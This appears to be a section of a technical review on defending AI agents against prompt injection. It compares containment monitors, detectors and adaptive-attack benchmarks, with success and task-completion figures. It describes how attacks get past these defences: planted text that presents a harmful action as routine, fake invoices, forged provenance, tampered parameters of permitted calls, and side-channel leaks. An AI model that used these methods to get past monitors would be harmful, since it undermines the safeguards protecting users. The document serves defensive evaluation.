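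To prevent this, the agencies recommend isolating agents from one another, checking permission for each request, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Agents should not be able to alter their own logs. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions count as high-impact. If the agent decided this, planted text could cause it to treat an action as needing no approval.

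Auto mode only partly fits this advice. The agencies suggest having a second agent check tasks against a policy, which is roughly what the classifier does. But they also want human approval before any high-impact action, and when the classifier allows such an action, no person has approved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The agencies also suggest having a person check actions where a mistake would do serious harm, and they give outgoing network traffic as one example. If the company asked its employees to approve every connection, the constant prompts would wear them down. It would do better to put the mail and calendar servers on a fixed list of approved destinations and ask employees only about new ones.

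Commenting on an incident involving agents in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software weaknesses make unsafe actions by agents more likely. It again recommended that people review and approve agents' actions.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in June, is more favourable to wide use of agents but makes the same main technical point. Because research on prompt injection is still immature, the brief advises against relying on detection alone and favours fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text can override. It treats classifiers as an addition to these limits.

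The brief expresses more doubt about human approval. It supports confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Reviewing every output also becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

One open question is how to grant permission only for as long as a task needs it. This is easy enough for a task like processing a single invoice. But an assistant that updates an employee's calendar from their inbox every morning would need either a standing permission, which an attacker could exploit on any day, or a new approval each morning, and the employee would soon stop reading the requests.

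## How well containment holds when attackers adapt

Most figures for containment so far come from each system's own developers, who tested it against attacks written in advance. Model-level defences looked just as good in such tests until *The Attacker Moves Second* let attackers adapt to the defence. Only a few researchers have tested containment this way. Their results suggest that fixed code is harder to beat than a detector, but some systems stay secure largely because they stop the agent from doing its job.

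### Why a low rate can mislead

A test with fixed attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, but a real attacker can reword a failed message and try again. A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. A defence that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly on that agent.

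Other defences achieve a low attack success rate by deleting text the agent needs. PIGuard, a detector that removes suspicious sentences, stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

Testing with old attacks can also hide differences between defences. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of a selection of existing attacks succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

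### What a fair test needs

To beat a detector, an attacker has to make planted text look harmless. To beat fixed code, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, or else change the rules or the records they depend on. Narisetty and colleagues therefore propose a test in which the attacker knows the policy and tries several approaches:

- rewriting the planted text repeatedly against the monitor in use
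- forging the record of where data came from, if outsiders can influence it
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for hidden routes by which the monitor's own behaviour leaks information

Useful evaluations of containment would report task completion alongside attack success, as well as the extra computation required and how often the system asks the user for approval. The number of requests matters because a system could score well by passing every hard decision to a simulated user who always answers correctly, while a real user would soon stop reading the requests.

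Tests should also vary the attacker's goals. Most benchmarks test whether planted text can make an agent call a tool unrelated to the task. Xiang and colleagues point out that a real attacker might change a detail of a call the user wanted, so that the agent sends $1,000 instead of $100, for example. They suggest that a benchmark should at least let testers give the attacking model a description of the defence.

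### The independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a small test of this kind on Progent, the monitor that checks each tool call against a policy written by a model. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the model that writes the policies. It paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every attacker goal, for 160 cases. It excluded the travel suite because the model kept getting stuck in very long loops. The whole test was run three times.

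Their adapted attack targeted the policy model, the only part of Progent that depends on a model's judgement. The planted text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the policy model might add a permission for it. The table gives averages over the three runs with no defence, with Progent against the standard attack, and with Progent against the adapted attack.

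| Suite | Attack success: none / standard / adapted | Tasks completed under attack: none / standard / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 1.9% / 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% / 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% / 10.8% / 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% / 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 56.3% / 28.5% / 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% / 4.2% / 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% / 25.8% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. This fits the Progent paper, which reports that adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. But the agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The paper's tests with GPT-4o showed almost no drop in completed tasks, so the small model probably wrote worse policies.

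No attack succeeded in the workspace suite even without Progent, so the suite provides no evidence about Progent's security. In a typical run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the agent received the planted text and ignored it. The user had asked only a question about the calendar, and the agent did nothing but answer it.

The adapted attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that making the harmful action sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They didn't run the adapted attack against the undefended agent, which would have tested this.

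Attacks succeeded less often overall, but not in every suite. The percentages imply that successful attacks fell from 13 to 5 out of 120 in Slack but rose from 4 to 8 out of 216 in banking. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 percentage points it is larger than either of the standard deviations they report for banking (0.7 and 1.3). With so few successes, the rise could still easily be chance.

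Progent held against the attack tested, and the conclusion is limited to that attack. The tests didn't include a gradient attack or one that achieves its goal using only permitted tools.

### A stronger automated attacker

AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues also published in June 2026, is a broader test that covers ten defences, including four forms of containment, on agents running five models. For each attacker goal, a language model writes a planted text, receives a count of how many times it succeeded, identifies what might have gone wrong and writes another. This process runs for six rounds, and the model isn't told which defence is in place. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on three AgentDojo suites, with 389 attack cases.

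| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (a model that removes injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

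The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed rate because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better.

PIGuard had appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but it failed against adaptive texts that resembled ordinary data, such as a bill with false payment details and no sentence that read like an instruction. Containment held up better. Across the five models, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent and 1.8% against CaMeL. DRIFT, which also uses a model to judge outside instructions as it works, was less consistent. On every model, the adaptive attack succeeded against it at least twice as often as the fixed attack, with a maximum success rate of 9.0%.

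The adaptive attack also succeeded more often when the user left more to outside text. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything. The rate rose to 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail, as in the invoice job, and to 54.2% when the user told it to follow whatever instructions a document contained.

Progent and DRIFT mostly avoided this pattern because, on open-ended requests, they often permitted only tools that read data. This restriction blocks attacks that need other tools, along with any user tasks that need them. Even so, 5 of 24 adaptive attacks on open-ended requests succeeded against Progent when the agent ran DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

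AutoDojo probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The attacker had only six rounds and practised on versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a different supporting model from the one in the final test. More information doesn't always help an attacker, though. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The new texts were better at getting past the detector but worse at directing the agent, much like the adapted attack on Progent.

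### Is containment stronger than a model-level defence?

Narisetty and colleagues contrast the 2.6% from the Progent test with the rates above 90% that adaptive attacks achieved against most of the model-level defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they call the contrast suggestive. The two studies used different models and tasks. The Progent test used a single handmade template, while *The Attacker Moves Second* used large computing budgets and hundreds of human attackers. It also didn't test containment.

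AutoDojo offers a fairer comparison because it tested both kinds of defence against the same attacker on the same tasks. Containment did clearly better against that moderate attacker. AutoDojo isn't an entirely neutral source, since Ma also led the development of ROPE. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of defence against an attack as strong as the one that broke the twelve model-level defences.

The advantage also shrinks when the agent's own model is resistant. Without a defence, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of its tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded 1.8% of the time. Progent and CaMeL both reduced the attack's success rate to 0.5%, but task completion fell to 63.2% with Progent and 40.4% with CaMeL. A company might accept fewer completed tasks from an agent that makes payments, but probably not from one that only sorts mail.

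### When the task requires a new plan

AgentDojo makes containment look more practical than it is, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require a new plan or policy. Xiang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks create "a false sense of utility and security".

The count of six comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced the 60-task benchmark that Ma and colleagues used to test ROPE. The benchmark has 560 attack cases, and its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction in outside content. For instance, a bank might e-mail a one-time code before it accepts a payment, or the agent might have to fill in a web form to receive an invoice. A defence that ignores all outside instructions can't complete such tasks.

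Li and colleagues tested Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL on this benchmark with AgentDojo's standard attack. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed with no attack, then the attack success rate.

| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 0% / 0% |
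| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% / 11.9% | 13.3% / 0.0% | 33.3% / 3.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% / 11.9% | 3.3% / 0.5% | 11.7% / 5.9% | 0% / 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security means little here because its agent completed no tasks, which left an attacker little to exploit. Progent can update its policy, but Li and colleagues found that its policy model had difficulty choosing permissions from a larger set of tools. The mistakes accumulated over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

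Li and colleagues conclude that training a model to resist injections may be more practical. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks and let through 9.0% of the attacks. But AgentDyn's main attack doesn't adapt to the defense, and *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks broke the same kind of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, and say they mainly wanted to measure usefulness.

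Their set-up may also have been unusually hard on containment. They told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so no one could approve a wider policy or an unusual payment. Some of the researchers also helped develop DRIFT, which preserved the most usefulness of the three.

ROPE suggests that containment need not reduce task completion this much. When Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 2.9% of the time against ROPE. Adding ROPE lowered the agent's task completion from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Independent researchers would need to repeat this test before a company relied on ROPE.

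Containment can also fail when developers move it to a different kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands instead of structured tool calls. Neither measurably improved security, although this result applies only to those adaptations. One shell command can do many things, so a control has to determine what the command will do before it can apply a rule.

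### What gets through when every check works

Narisetty and colleagues end by asking whether an adaptive attack could succeed using only the actions an agent is allowed to take. Zhang and colleagues' Amazon benchmark on task tampering partly answers this, because its attacks generally change a call that the task needs anyway. Averaged over five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with Progent, while task completion without an attack fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. In a closer analysis of two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted.

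CaMeL reduced attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of the tasks. The best compromise was a part of DRIFT that uses a model to find and delete suspicious text. It let through 6.6% of the attacks and completed 98.0% of the tasks, and adding DRIFT's checks on the agent's plan didn't improve on this. In this test, a model-level defence was more useful than rules about tool calls. Zhang and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to each defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often against any of them.

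False values are only one way to misuse permitted actions. If the office assistant is allowed to reply to a supplier, planted text could lead it to accept a price increase in an ordinary reply, sent with the correct tool to the correct recipient.

An attack can also harm the user without any tool call. If the employee asks for a summary of the invoice and the summary includes an attacker's bank account, the employee may send the payment there themselves. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that only change the text an agent produces.

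Information can also leak through hidden routes, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. A monitor like Progent has a more basic limitation, because it receives only the names and parameters of tool calls and has no record of how the model derived a parameter from untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues therefore leave open whether anyone can add reliable data tracking to an existing agent without changing how its model runs.

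Even when software tracks data and applies a correct rule, the rule can fail if the record is wrong. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the version of FIDES that developers can deploy treats data with a missing label as trusted. If a developer forgot to label one source of incoming mail, the software would therefore treat strangers' messages as trusted, like the company's own data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar failure between agents, in which one agent passed on untrusted data and the next received it as an instruction.

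In the invoice job, a false value can pass through several working defences. Suppose an invoice is due on 3 November under the contract, but the supplier writes 24 November in its e-mail so it can charge a late fee. The assistant reads the e-mail and tries to add the later date to the calendar.

| Check | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | May the assistant write to this calendar? | Yes |
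| Tool-call policy | Is it the user's own calendar, with no guests and a date in the next 90 days? | Yes |
| Fixed plan | Did the plan include a calendar event before the assistant read the e-mail? | Yes |
| Origin of the date | Does the date appear in the supplier's authenticated e-mail? | Yes |
| Network limit | Is the calendar server on the approved list? | Yes |
| User approval | Does the event match the invoice? | Yes |

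Every answer is correct and would be the same if the date were true. Conflux would block the event, but only because it also blocks dates from honest suppliers. To catch the lie, the company needs a second source for the date, such as the payment terms in the signed contract. If nobody compares the two, the company pays three weeks late, although the supplier still can't use the assistant to read other mail or send out a contract.
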